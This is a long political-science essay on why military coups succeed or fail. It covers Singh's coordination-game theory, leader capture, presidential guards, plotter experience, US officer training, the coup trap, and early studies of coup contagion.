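When Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had fought for or against various coups, most said their politics had little to do with which side they took. This is evidence against the election view, which holds that officers side with whoever they think is right. A historian of Nazi Germany described the July 1944 plot to Orbach in those terms, as the country's last ballot, with the generals as the only voters. Popular plotters can also lose. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt against the Venezuelan president Carlos Andrés Pérez had widespread support but failed. Singh attributes the failure to a garbled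 message, according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz's review of his book in The Strategy Bridge.

Singh argues instead that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what most others will do. Officers want this partly because those who back the loser may go to prison or worse, and commanders don't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause. Officers are also afraid of starting a civil war, as Singh explained in a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). The Spanish Civil War began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed, and Singh says officers are haunted by it. Some officers told him they had backed the side that seemed to be winning, although they would have preferred the other.

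### Ten units and two outcomes

Suppose there are ten army units near the capital, and each commander will join a coup only if he expects at least six of the ten, including his own, to join. If the commanders all expect everyone to join, everyone does, and if they all expect nobody to join, nobody does, so either expectation proves correct.

Both outcomes are stable, because no commander gains by switching sides alone. Anything in between is unstable. If four of the ten units have joined and everyone can see this, those four have reason to go back to barracks, but if seven have joined, the other three have reason to follow.

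The ten units have the same weapons and political opinions in both outcomes, and only their commanders' expectations differ. If everyone expects five units to join, none will, but if everyone expects six, all ten will. Both sides therefore try to make their own victory look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". Broadcasts have played a large part in the history of coups because they reach every commander at once, and each commander knows that the others have heard them too.

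Force and loyalty still matter because they limit how much expectations can affect the outcome. Suppose three commanders will join the coup and three will defend the government, whatever happens. The other four face the same problem as before, and the coup ends up with either seven units or three. If six commanders were committed to the coup, it would win no matter what the rest believed, and if five were committed to the government, the coup could never reach six.

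In the model built by Baker and colleagues, a coup succeeds if the share of people who take part is at least as large as the regime's strength. This produces the same three zones. Some regimes are so weak that they fall even if hardly anyone joins, and some are so strong that they would survive even if everyone did. For those in between, the result depends on how many people join.

The ten-unit example does not determine which of its two outcomes will happen. Baker and colleagues address this with a global game, a model in which each participant has a slightly different private impression of the regime's strength. Under certain conditions, the game has only one possible outcome, in which people join if the regime looks weaker than some cut-off.

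The cut-off is easiest to work out when everyone's impression is very accurate. Consider an officer whose impression falls exactly at the cut-off. He has no idea whether other officers see the regime as slightly weaker or slightly stronger than he does, so for him any share of joiners between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the coup needs a share *t* of the army, he puts its chance of success at 1 − *t*. He is undecided when that equals *C* / (*B* + *C*), the same expression as the simple launch threshold, where *B* is what he gains from success and *C* is what he loses from failure. Therefore

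*t* = *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If failing is three times as bad as winning is good, *t* is 25%, and the coup succeeds only if a quarter of the army or less is enough to bring down the government. If it takes 40%, the government survives even if every soldier wants it gone, because each is too afraid that the others will stay at home.

That figure illustrates the logic and is not a forecast. Baker and colleagues mention laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to the predictions of global games. Models in which people think only a few steps ahead about one another often predicted behaviour better.

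### When officers' own preferences count

Officers also care who wins, and Singh accounts for this by analysing coups as a battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Suppose one officer favours the coup and another favours the government. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both back the side he prefers, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they fight each other.

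If *q* is the probability that the other officer will back the coup, the officer who prefers the coup should join when 2*q* is at least 1 − *q*, or when *q* is at least one third. The officer who prefers the government should join when *q* is at least 2(1 − *q*), or two thirds. Below one third both back the government, and above two thirds both back the coup. They follow their own preferences only between those values, when the outcome looks uncertain.

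The popularity of a cause could decide a close contest but not a lopsided one. Stronger preferences matter in a wider range of contests. For example, an officer who valued a government victory nine times as much as a peaceful coup victory would need to be 90% sure that the other officer was joining the coup before joining it himself.

### What Singh's evidence supports

Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Singh's detailed case studies cover seven episodes in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and one case from elsewhere, the Soviet coup of 1991, included as a hard test because it failed even though the top officers supported it. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that Singh's book draws on hundreds of hours of interviews.

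Orbach doubts that this selection can support a general theory. It starts in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of the eight case studies come from one country. Rabinowitz also points out in The Strategy Bridge that one of the Ghanaian cases, from 1975, was a self-coup, which most scholars would not count as a coup.

The statistical evidence for coordination is indirect, because no dataset records what officers expected one another to do. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) finds the book's case studies convincing but notes that its numerical evidence relies on just two patterns: coups succeed more often when their leaders rank higher, and where earlier coups succeeded.

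Singh explains the effect of past coups through expectations. Officers who remember a successful coup think the next one may succeed too, and expect their colleagues to think the same. Rabinowitz isn't persuaded, since officers could easily blame an earlier failure on its leaders' incompetence. National success rates are another reason to think the effect is modest. If each outcome made the same outcome more likely next time, these rates should diverge, but among the countries with the most attempts, only Venezuela's clearly stands out.

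### Why rank matters

Singh classifies coups by the rank of their leaders. Coups from the top are usually led by generals, those from the middle by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and those from the bottom by captains, lieutenants, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. Nearly 70% of the attempts from the top succeeded. About a quarter of the 197 attempts from the middle and bottom succeeded, assuming all the other attempts on Singh's list came from the top. If the leaders of some attempts could not be classified, the success rate for the middle and bottom was probably somewhat higher.

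Singh argues that generals do better because they can more easily convince other officers that the coup has already won. They have connections throughout the army, people are used to obeying them, and their claim to have the army behind them is at least plausible. Majors and colonels command the fighting units directly but have less influence over other units. Captains and sergeants have even less, so they must rely more on force, and their coups are more likely to turn violent.

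Sutton objects that generals may simply have more firepower. A general can order thousands of soldiers into the streets, some of whom may not know they are taking part in a coup. The battle view and the coordination view both predict generals will win more often, so success rates by rank cannot show which view is right.

Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time and coups by combat officers 29%. These rates are of some help because they are based on the plotters' political position instead of their rank. De Bruin's data on rank cover 381 of the 477 coups on Albrecht and colleagues' list, and the two classifications differ in 89 of those 381 (23%). In 49 cases, a general took part in what Albrecht and colleagues call a combat officers' coup, and in the other 40, an elite officers' coup had no general among the plotters.

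Nasser was a colonel during both of his coups in Egypt, but Albrecht and colleagues classify them differently. They count the first as a combat officers' coup, even though a general took part, and the second as an elite coup, because by then Nasser belonged to the junta.

The 76.4% success rate for political insiders is slightly higher than Singh's figure for generals. If firepower alone decided the outcome, rank should predict success better than political position does, because it is a better guide to how many troops an officer commands. The result favours Singh, since insiders are well placed to know what other powerful people will do and to influence them. But the comparison is rough, because the two lists cover different years and many insiders, such as chiefs of staff, have both connections and troops. Junta members who push out a colleague also have a much easier task than outsiders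 who must overthrow a whole government.

Researchers disagree even about which kind of officer leads the most coups. Combat officers led 60% of the coups on Albrecht and colleagues' list. But in *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) sorted the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 by seniority and found that high-ranking officers were the largest group. Both findings can be right, because many armies have promoted so many people that some generals have no political influence.

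A coup can fail even when senior officers support it. In 1991 the Soviet plotters had the army's senior officers on their side and had detained the incumbent, Mikhail Gorbachev. But Boris Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the public and much of the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them, and the plotters came to believe this too.

### Führer, emperor and crowd

Orbach thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology and civilians, and gives two examples from before 1950. One is the attempt by German officers to kill Hitler and take over the state on 20 July 1944. Many of their colleagues wavered while it was unclear whether he had survived. After Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some supporters of the plot abandoned it. Both sides had assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters as long as Hitler lived.

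In February 1936 a group of junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. The army's senior generals were divided, and some undecided officers began to lean towards the rebels. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to crush the revolt. Because most Japanese officers regarded the emperor as divine, nobody with influence could support the coup after his order.

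Coordination can explain both examples. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had to consider whether his own men, and everybody else's, would follow him. After Hirohito's order, every Japanese officer could predict what the others were likely to do. But if ideology, an emperor or a crowd can all count as influences on what soldiers expect, the theory could be made to fit any result afterwards.

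Singh's theory is easier to test if it claims only that officers will join the side they expect to win, even if they dislike it. The 1967 coup attempt in Ghana seems to count against this narrower claim. Singh argues that the plotters nearly won because they controlled the news and left senior officers too confused to oppose them. But Rabinowitz notes that the coup collapsed when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Those officers evidently did not wait to see which side the rest of the army would join.

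Singh's interviews with officers are better evidence, since many told him they had followed the likely winner. But they were speaking years later, and wanting to avoid bloodshed is a flattering reason for changing sides. Singh knows that such accounts can be unreliable. In his interview with Democracy Paradox, he describes plotters who convincingly explained their coup as a response to a president's undemocratic behaviour, but had started planning it years before that behaviour began.

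Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is the hardest case for Singh's claim that street protests don't stop coups. The plotters occupied a major television station and announced that they had taken over, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. In an analysis published that month, Carnegie Endowment (2016) judged this public response the most important reason for the failure. The other two reasons it gave were that the plotters could not gather enough forces because they were acting outside the chain of command, and that they failed to gain control of key institutions in the capital.

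A single case cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, and officers outside the chain of command might have lost even if the streets had been empty. But the crowds very likely affected what soldiers expected, because they made it obvious that the plotters were not in control. Singh accepts something similar about uprisings, telling Democracy Paradox that whether protesters succeed often depends on soldiers refusing to fire on them, as in Egypt in 2011. Protesters can therefore affect the outcome by influencing soldiers, and the flat claim that they don't matter is probably wrong.

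### Capturing the leader

Coups aim to remove a particular person, so plotters who have captured that person seem more likely to win. For a long time, nobody had checked this across many countries. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025, *Armed Forces & Society*) did so for 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded.

Matthews used news reports, biographies and histories to establish whether the plotters held the leader at any point. Leaders who later escaped or whom the plotters killed in custody count as captured, but those who were surrounded and never detained do not. The statistical model also accounts for whether a general led the coup, the size and funding of the army, the country's income, its history of coups and several other factors. For an otherwise typical attempt, it estimates a success rate of about 84% if the plotters capture the leader and 25% if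 they don't.

Capturing the leader probably helps a coup succeed. A captive leader cannot rally supporters or give orders, and undecided officers who hear of the capture have reason to think the government is finished. When plotters arrested Donald Reid Cabral, the head of the Dominican Republic's government, in April 1965, most of the armed forces stayed passive. Many of the national police, whom the government had organised as a counterweight to the army, joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. But within days the armed forces had split and the country was in a civil war.

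But capture may also be a sign that the coup is already winning. When generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam in November 1963, he escaped from his palace and surrendered the next morning, after the palace had fallen and most of the army near Saigon had turned against him. The contest was effectively over by then, but Matthews's data would treat his capture the same as one in the first minutes of a coup, because they record whether the plotters ever held the leader and not when.

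Strong plots may also be better at both capturing leaders and winning. Suppose half of all attempts are strong and have an 80% chance of success, while the other half are weak and have a 20% chance. Suppose too that strong plots capture the leader 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, and that capture doesn't affect the outcome. Attempts that captured the leader would then succeed 68% of the time and the others 32%, a gap of 36 percentage points that capture did nothing to cause.

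Matthews found a 59-point gap, which remains after the model allows for the leader's rank. That adjustment should remove some of the difference between strong and weak plots. This difference could explain the whole gap only if plots fell very neatly into two groups, one that nearly always succeeds at both tasks and one that nearly always fails at both. So capture probably helps plotters, but by less than 59 points. Data on when officers change sides would narrow this down. If capture causes success, officers should change sides after it, whereas if it is only a sign of success, most of those who switch should have done so already.

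Capturing the leader is neither necessary nor sufficient for a coup to succeed. The Soviet plotters detained Gorbachev in 1991, but their coup failed. The Thai army overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006 while he was in New York.

### Guards and foreign troops

Many leaders have a presidential guard, a small elite force that protects them and does not take orders from the regular army. Matthews estimates that plotters capture the leader in about 56% of attempts where there is no such guard and 28% where there is one. When generals lead the coup, the figures are 69% and 39%. These estimates leave out coups in which the guard was part of the plot or the leader was abroad.

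Combining these figures with those for capture gives a rough idea of how much guards might affect the outcome. The success rate would be about 58% without a guard (0.556 × 0.84 + 0.444 × 0.252) and about 42% with one (0.281 × 0.84 + 0.719 × 0.252). That 16-point difference assumes that capture has its full estimated effect, so the guards' effect through capture is probably smaller. Guards could also help in other ways, for instance by showing the rest of the army that somebody is resisting.

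De Bruin's research also suggests that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside its command (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, 2021). This doesn't fit well with the idea that plotters act once their odds of success reach a fixed threshold, because guards would then make attempts rarer but no less successful. Plotters may underestimate how hard the guards will fight, or their odds may rise in jumps that guards make smaller, so that plotters act with odds closer to the threshold.

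If plotters take guards into account, guards may give more protection than Matthews's figures imply, because hopeless attempts would never appear in the data and those that go ahead despite a guard would tend to be better prepared. Matthews also tried a model that allows for this selection, and the main results held up in nearly all the alternative versions.

A leader's guard can delay a coup even when it is far too small to defeat one, as Diem's did in November 1960, three years before his death. Rebel officers surrounded his palace in Saigon and controlled much of the rest of the city. The guard held them off while other officers were still making up their minds, which gave Diem time to appeal to army divisions outside the capital. Loyal officers brought their troops in and surrounded the rebels. In 1963 far fewer troops could come to his aid, because the generals had won over most of the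 nearby army.

In Mali in August 2020, by contrast, soldiers detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta without serious resistance, and he announced his resignation on television, asking whether he really had a choice. The National Guard, whose duties included protecting political buildings, guarded foreign embassies and otherwise stayed out of it. Nobody gave undecided officers a reason to think the government might survive.

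A large separate force may not protect a leader who has no dedicated guard. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a loyal militia of about 30,000 but no dedicated guard at his house. In August 1975 two army battalions under junior officers killed him there while other soldiers kept the militia in its bases. This fits Matthews's finding that a specialised guard matters more than the total number of separate forces.

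Incumbents in Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026 also survived with the help of guards or foreign forces. In Benin, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but loyal troops defeated them with military support from neighbouring Nigeria. The announcement was unlikely to convince people for long because Talon was free and had Nigeria's support.

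Foreign troops have an effect that domestic units usually cannot match, because foreign commanders don't have to worry about how the rest of the local army will behave. In the ten-unit example with three units committed to each side, suppose foreign help raises the number of units the coup needs from six to eight. Even if all four undecided commanders joined, the coup would have only seven units, so they have no reason to join and the coup can no longer win.

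Guards protect a leader only as long as they are loyal, and they are closer to the leader than any other armed force. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard, under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew the country's elected president. The next day, the head of Liberia's armed forces, Prince C. Johnson III, urged West African governments to limit the power of such units, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). Matthews leaves out coups that guards helped to plan, so the estimates measure how much a loyal guard protects a leader. A ruler deciding whether to create a guard would also have to consider the chance that it will turn on him.

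## Where plotters with no previous attempt get their competence

A plotter's competence is the difference that his judgment and skill make to his chances of success, with his position, opponents and luck held fixed. Judgment includes choosing when to act and knowing when to call off the coup. Position has to be held fixed because a defence minister and a captain with the same abilities would have very different chances. If an ordinary colonel in charge of a certain regiment would succeed against a certain government 40% of the time, and a particular colonel in the same post would succeed 55% of the time, that colonel's competence adds 15 percentage points to his chances.

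One coup provides very little evidence about its leader's competence. If able plotters in a given position would win 60% of the time and clumsy ones 40%, and half of the people in that position are able, someone who wins once is 60% likely to be able, up from 50% before the result. Two wins raise this to 69%. It takes eight wins in a row to exceed 95%, and hardly anyone launches that many coups.

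Plotters also don't need to be good at coups in an absolute sense. Bruce Farcau, who published a book on coups in 1994, thought that even successful ones often look improvised, and that the winning side is the one that "simply made the fewest blunders". The officers defending the government have usually never faced a coup either.

### What an ordinary career teaches

Much of a coup is normal military work. Officers spend years moving soldiers, keeping in touch with other units and getting people to act together when plans go wrong. But none of this is practice for giving an illegal order. A commander whose battalion has obeyed him for years may never have asked it to turn on the government. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, even senior commanders could not count on obedience.

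People inside a government also know things about it that outsiders don't, such as which ministers distrust each other and how the leader's guards work. This knowledge is much less useful to someone who has lost their post. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian lieutenant colonel, had more formal education in strategy than most plotters. He took a master's degree in strategic security studies in the United States and then commanded the force that protected Gambia's dictator, Yahya Jammeh. Jammeh later purged him, which left him without a command. Sanneh fled to the United States and helped to organise a small group of exiles for a coup attempt in 2014. His six-page strategy paper was full of terms from Pentagon doctrine, but the attempt failed.

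Even a plotter who still has his job has mostly seen his colleagues when supporting the government was the safe choice. An officer who wants to keep his job will seem loyal whatever he thinks, so a plotter may work beside him for years without learning what he would do in a coup.

Under the definition above, most of the advantage that a general's authority gives him in a coup comes from position, not competence, because he would have it even if he were no more skilled than a major. But reaching high rank usually takes years of persuading equals and dealing with rivals, which builds skill. He has not tested how much of his authority survives when the government tells everyone to stop obeying him.

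Officers can also gain standing beyond their rank. Amadou Sanogo, who led the Malian coup of March 2012, had taught English in the army and was well known and liked among ordinary soldiers. He had trained in the United States and wore a US Marine Corps pin. Bruce Whitehouse, an analyst of the coup, argued that the pin set Sanogo apart from other officers because it suggested special knowledge and access to power outside Mali.

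Plotters who have never attempted a coup often live in a country where someone else has. Of the 457 attempts on Powell and Thyne's original list, 363 (79%) followed an earlier one in the same country. According to Good Authority, Singh found that 80% of sub-Saharan African countries, 67% of Latin American ones and half of Asian ones had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000. Officers in these countries may remember who joined the last coup, who held back and what happened to the losers.

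Some plotters who had never led a coup had taken part in someone else's. In January 1963, soldiers in Togo killed President Sylvanus Olympio in what *Path Dependence Through Structural Constraints* (Balaji, 2025) calls the first coup in post-colonial West Africa. Étienne Eyadéma, who supposedly shot Olympio, led a coup for the first time in 1967 and succeeded. The usual lists of coups name only the main leaders, so nobody knows how many other "first-time" plotters had served in an earlier one.

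Memories of past coup attempts are also of limited use, because they concern the previous government's defences. A Libyan officer who had studied the last failed attempt against Gaddafi would have planned against defences that no longer existed.

### Does training officers produce coups?

If professional skill matters, giving officers more of it should affect coups. The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign officers, and two political scientists studied whether this training affected coups in 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They concentrated on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a programme whose courses last between a few weeks and a year. Many people expected IMET to prevent coups because it teaches human rights and civilian control of the military alongside professional subjects.

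They found the opposite. Military-backed coup attempts occurred in 5.3% of country-years that followed some IMET training and 2.7% of those that followed none. That comparison proves little by itself, because rich countries rarely qualify for IMET and rarely have coups. So they used a statistical model that controlled for income, economic growth, democracy, civil war, military spending, the time since the last coup and several other factors. In the model, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of training roughly doubled a country's probability of an attempt. They also matched country-years that had training with similar ones that had none, and again found more attempts in those with training.

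Coups probably weren't causing the training. The United States often suspends IMET after a coup, and countries that have gone a long time without one tend to receive more. The researchers also found no clear effect from other American military aid, and no link between training and coups that lacked military backing. Both results suggest that something about the trained officers matters. The remaining worry is that the United States may favour governments whose instability diplomats can see but the data don't capture.

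They argue that training differs from other aid because a government can offset most kinds of help to its army. If foreigners pay for weapons, the government can spend the money it saves on a rival force. But it can do little to offset an officer's education, which stays with the officer.

It is harder to establish what training adds. It could be skill, but it could also be confidence, standing among other officers, or protection from punishment. The Young Turks, a Thai group whose leaders had trained in the United States, are an example of such protection. After their coup attempt failed in 1981, the group's 52 members spent five weeks in custody, went through an apology ceremony and rejoined the army. Training also introduces officers to one another. Three of the four junior officers who started the successful Gambian coup of 1994 had attended American courses in 1990 and 1991.

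These explanations predict different success rates. Officers who become more confident without becoming more capable should launch more coups and fail more often. So should officers who expect a light punishment, because they will accept worse odds. Skill and standing improve the odds, so they should lead to more attempts without lowering the success rate. They might raise it if plotters don't act as soon as their odds become acceptable.

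The study's estimates suggest that skill or standing is a more likely explanation than confidence alone. More spending on training was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points, or around 150%, in a country's yearly probability of a successful coup. If successes rose to 2.5 times their earlier level while attempts doubled, the success rate per attempt would rise by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different models and measures of training. But there is no sign of the large increase in hopeless attempts that confidence alone would produce.

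To separate the effect of skill from that of standing, researchers would need data on individual officers. They could compare officers who took a course with those who were selected but could not go, perhaps because of a budget cut, to see what the course itself adds. They could also compare courses. If an English course raised the risk of a coup as much as one in infantry tactics, standing would be the better explanation. Sanogo took both kinds of course, so his case fits either explanation.

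### The coup trap

Countries that have had a coup are more likely to have another, which political scientists call the coup trap. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that poverty made coups more likely, but that a past coup raised the risk of further ones even after accounting for low income. They found little evidence that coups slow income growth, so the trap did not seem to work by making countries poorer. Later research cited by Gassebner and colleagues does find that coups harm growth, which would leave poverty as part of the explanation.

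Plotters may learn from earlier coups. Balaji argues that early coups in West Africa showed dissatisfied soldiers that a coup could work, and that each success gave other officers more reason to side with the next group of plotters. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that a coup in the past five years is associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. It also suggests that past coups show that a coup is feasible and make it easier for later plotters to coordinate.

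But the same pattern would appear even if nobody learned anything. Imagine that half of all countries are fragile, with a 10% chance of a coup attempt every year, and the other half are stable, with a 1% chance. A country that has just had an attempt is probably fragile, so its average risk next year is 9.2%, compared with 5.3% for a country that has just had a quiet year. Past attempts predict new ones in this example only because attempts are more common in fragile countries. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) similarly argues that lasting features such as low economic development keep a state at higher risk until they change, although Brosio also thinks that coups make further coups more likely.

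Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it. Gassebner and colleagues did this in some of the regressions behind their finding that past coups reliably predict new ones, using monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. But a weakness that lasts for ten years and then goes away could still produce several coups close together without any of them causing the next.

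A coup can also cause another one by weakening the government rather than by teaching plotters. New juntas have broken the rules about who may rule, and they often have ambitious members who think they should be in charge. Balaji cites research by Dahl and Gleditsch in which fewer than 70% of coup leaders were still in power a year after taking it. In Togo, the government that followed the 1963 coup greatly increased the army's budget, which made the army more independent of civilian leaders.

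Balaji's comparison with Senegal fits two explanations equally well. Senegal has had no successful coup since independence in 1960, despite having many ethnic groups, separatist violence and the same colonial ruler as several of its coup-prone neighbours. A first successful coup may put a country on a different path, or Senegal may have had some strength its neighbours lacked, which prevented both a first coup and later ones.

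Failed attempts would make a better test because they give officers much of the same information about who will join and who will resist, but leave the old government in place. If the risk of another attempt rose only after successes, the likely reason would be that the new government was weak. If it also rose after failures, learning would be a more plausible explanation, although the failure might also have exposed an existing weakness.

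### First attempts and later ones

The coup trap concerns how often people attempt coups. If memories of earlier coups made plotters much more competent, one might also expect a country's first attempt to fail more often than its later ones. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the Powell and Thyne list. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, an older list from the Center for Systemic Peace, has enough detail to make the comparison for sub-Saharan Africa. Like Powell and Thyne's list, it counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least a week. Marshall does not publish totals for first and later attempts, so the totals here are a new count of the list's successful and failed attempts, excluding plots and allegations.

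| Period | First recorded attempt in a country | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1969 | 9 of 18 succeeded (50%) | 12 of 22 succeeded (55%) |
| 1970–2005 | 8 of 19 (42%) | 52 of 147 (35%) |
| Whole list | 17 of 37 (46%) | 64 of 169 (38%) |

First attempts succeeded slightly more often than later ones overall, but chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about a third of the time. Part of the gap also reflects dates, because coups succeeded more often before 1970, when about half of the first attempts took place. Allowing for chance, first attempts could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than later ones to about 25 points more likely. A modest handicap for plotters in a country with no previous attempt is therefore still possible, but a severe one looks very unlikely.

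The list leaves out Mobutu's first seizure of power in Congo in 1960 and puts General Soglo of Benin under the Central African Republic. Moving Soglo's coup to Benin leaves the totals unchanged. Failed attempts that went unreported are a more serious problem. If a small mutiny against a president in 1961 was never reported, the country's recorded "first" attempt was really its second, and the true success rate for first attempts is lower than the table suggests.

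First attempts also tended to face inexperienced governments. Many of these states had only just become independent, and their leaders had not yet had reason to set up rival forces or move suspect officers away from the capital. Later plotters knew more, but so did the governments they faced. Both sides could therefore have learned a good deal without the figures showing it. The figures could also miss learning by plotters alone if better-informed groups launched more coups instead of winning a larger share of them, as the threshold account would predict.

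Marshall's list also allows a check on Singh's idea that officers expect a coup to succeed if the last one did. The next attempt in the same country succeeded 26 times out of 71 (37%) after a successful coup and 38 times out of 98 (39%) after a failed one. An earlier success evidently gave the next plotters no large advantage in these countries. Singh's own evidence covers more of the world, and success may still encourage other officers to join but also attract weaker plotters.

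Worldwide, too, plotters in the countries with the most coups to learn from did no better than those elsewhere. In *coups and regimes*, an online analysis that uses Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, plotters succeeded in 68 of 154 attempts (44%) in the eleven countries with the most attempts, and in 177 of 337 (53%) everywhere else. Venezuela's 13 failures account for about half of that gap, and the rate in the other ten countries is 48%.

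### People who tried more than once

Following one person through several attempts should be the best way to see whether experience helps. The most famous example is Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian air force officer. Marshall records that he failed on 15 May 1979, then succeeded on 4 June 1979 and again on 31 December 1981.

Rawlings can't have become much more skilled in the 20 days between his failed coup and his first successful one, because he spent them in custody. But soldiers all over the country now knew who he was and what he wanted. The government had put him on trial in public, which made him a hero to many ordinary soldiers, and some of them broke him out of prison and overthrew the government.

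By 1981 Jerry Rawlings had also governed Ghana for several months before handing over to elected civilians. He had probably learned something about how the government worked and whom he could trust. He also had a large following and the standing of a former head of state, advantages he lacked when his coup attempt failed in May 1979. We can't tell how an unknown officer with the same experience would have done.

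Several others on Marshall's list failed once and succeeded later, usually after their circumstances had changed even more. Idriss Déby took part in a failed coup in Chad in April 1989, fled to Sudan and came back in December 1990 with a rebel army. Powell and Thyne's definition would count his victory as the end of a civil war, not a coup. François Bozizé and Ange Patassé were partners in a failed attempt in the Central African Republic in 1982. Patassé was later elected president and made Bozizé his army chief. After they fell out, Bozizé gathered a force in Chad and overthrew him in 2003. Bozizé had had 21 years to improve, but he also had troops and a foreign base that he had lacked in 1982.

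Other plotters failed despite having made earlier attempts. Emmanuel Bodjolle led Togo's successful coup in 1963 but failed when he tried again the following year. Another Togolese plotter, Noé Kutuklui, failed in both 1966 and 1970. In Mauritania, Colonel Ould Salek took power in 1978 but failed to retake it in 1982. General Ansumane Mané of Guinea-Bissau failed in 1998, succeeded in 1999 and failed again in 2000, when government troops killed him.

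Repeat plotters are too few and too unusual for their success rate to mean much. Plotters who fail normally get another chance only if they escape serious punishment and find new support. If 100 plotters fail and only the five who find a foreign backer try again, a high success rate among those five may reflect the foreign backing more than anything they learned from failing. Plotters who succeeded the first time and try again have usually lost power in between, and with it much of the position that helped them win.

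A fairer test would follow people whose position stayed roughly the same, such as mid-ranking officers who joined one coup as subordinates and later led another from a similar post. Comparing them with first-time leaders of the same rank in the same army would come much closer to measuring what experience adds. This would require the names of everyone who took part in each coup, but the published lists include only one or two names for most coups.

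## Whether a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely

Officers in a country that has never had a coup can still watch coups abroad. If they learn much from them, attempts should become more common after a coup nearby, because a plotter who has learned something useful, such as how other governments are likely to react, can act in circumstances that would otherwise have deterred him. Political scientists use the terms contagion and diffusion for cases where a coup in one country changes the probability of a coup in another. The probability can also fall, for instance if a coup frightens neighbouring governments into protecting themselves better.

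Many politicians assume that coups spread. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the president of the Dominican Republic warned of a "contagion effect" across the region, and in 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of an "epidemic" of coups. Scholars have tried to test the idea since the 1960s, but Powell (2023) remarked when introducing his article *Revisiting Coup Contagion* that people invoke it far more often than they seriously evaluate it.

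### Why coups bunch together

Sub-Saharan Africa had five coups in the first two months of 1966. Contagion could produce such a cluster, but so could geography, because coup-prone countries tend to have coup-prone neighbours. In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) give the hypothetical example of coups being ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe. A Latin American coup would then be ten times as likely to be followed soon by another in its region, even if coups abroad had no influence on plotters.

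A shock that hits several countries at once can have the same effect. Suppose two neighbouring countries export the same crop, and its price collapses one year in ten, putting both into recession. Each has a 20% chance of a coup in a recession year and a 2% chance in any other year, and officers in each country ignore what happens in the other. The second country then has a coup in 11.5% of the years when the first has one, but in only 3.5% of the years when the first does not. This is because a year in which the first country has a coup is more likely than not to be a recession year, when the second country's risk is also higher. Within recession years, the second country's risk is 20% whether or not the first has a coup.

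Coups in several countries may share a cause, such as a recession, rather than spread from one country to the next. Researchers call the difficulty of telling these apart Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who raised it about customs that different societies share. They can allow directly for a recession they know about. For shocks they cannot measure, they can compare each country only with others in the same year, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole world at once. This does not remove shocks confined to one region, such as West Africa. It can also remove too much, because if one famous coup encouraged officers everywhere equally, the comparison would remove that effect too.

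### The first studies

In 1974 Huff and Lutz reported that 38% of first coup attempts in sub-Saharan African countries came in the year after a coup in a neighbouring country. This is little evidence that coups spread unless we know how often a year follows a neighbour's coup. For a country with five neighbours, each with a one-in-ten chance of a coup each year, about 41% of years will follow a coup in at least one of them, so coincidence alone would account for the 38%.

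The best-known early test, by Li and Thompson in 1975, covered coup attempts worldwide from 1946 to 1970. They counted the attempts in each region each year and compared a model with a constant rate of attempts to one in which the rate could change from year to year. The second model fitted better in some regions. They also found that a region's count in one year was correlated with its count the year before. They described their evidence for contagion as "systematic if not overwhelming".

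Contagion would produce these results, but so would changes in the conditions that lead to coups. If independent coups strike at a steady rate of four a year, the variance of the yearly counts is also four. If the rate is two in half of the years and six in the other half, perhaps because of the world economy, the average is still four but the variance doubles to eight, without any coup causing another. Li and Thompson acknowledged that they could not separate the two explanations with their first method. The correlation between years has another weakness because it includes second coups in the same country, which the coup trap would produce even without contagion.

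Lutz in 1989 and Lunde in 1991 found that recent coups in sub-Saharan Africa made coups in other countries there more likely. They accounted for some differences between countries but not for changes over time, so they could have mistaken a decade of higher coup risk across the whole region for contagion.

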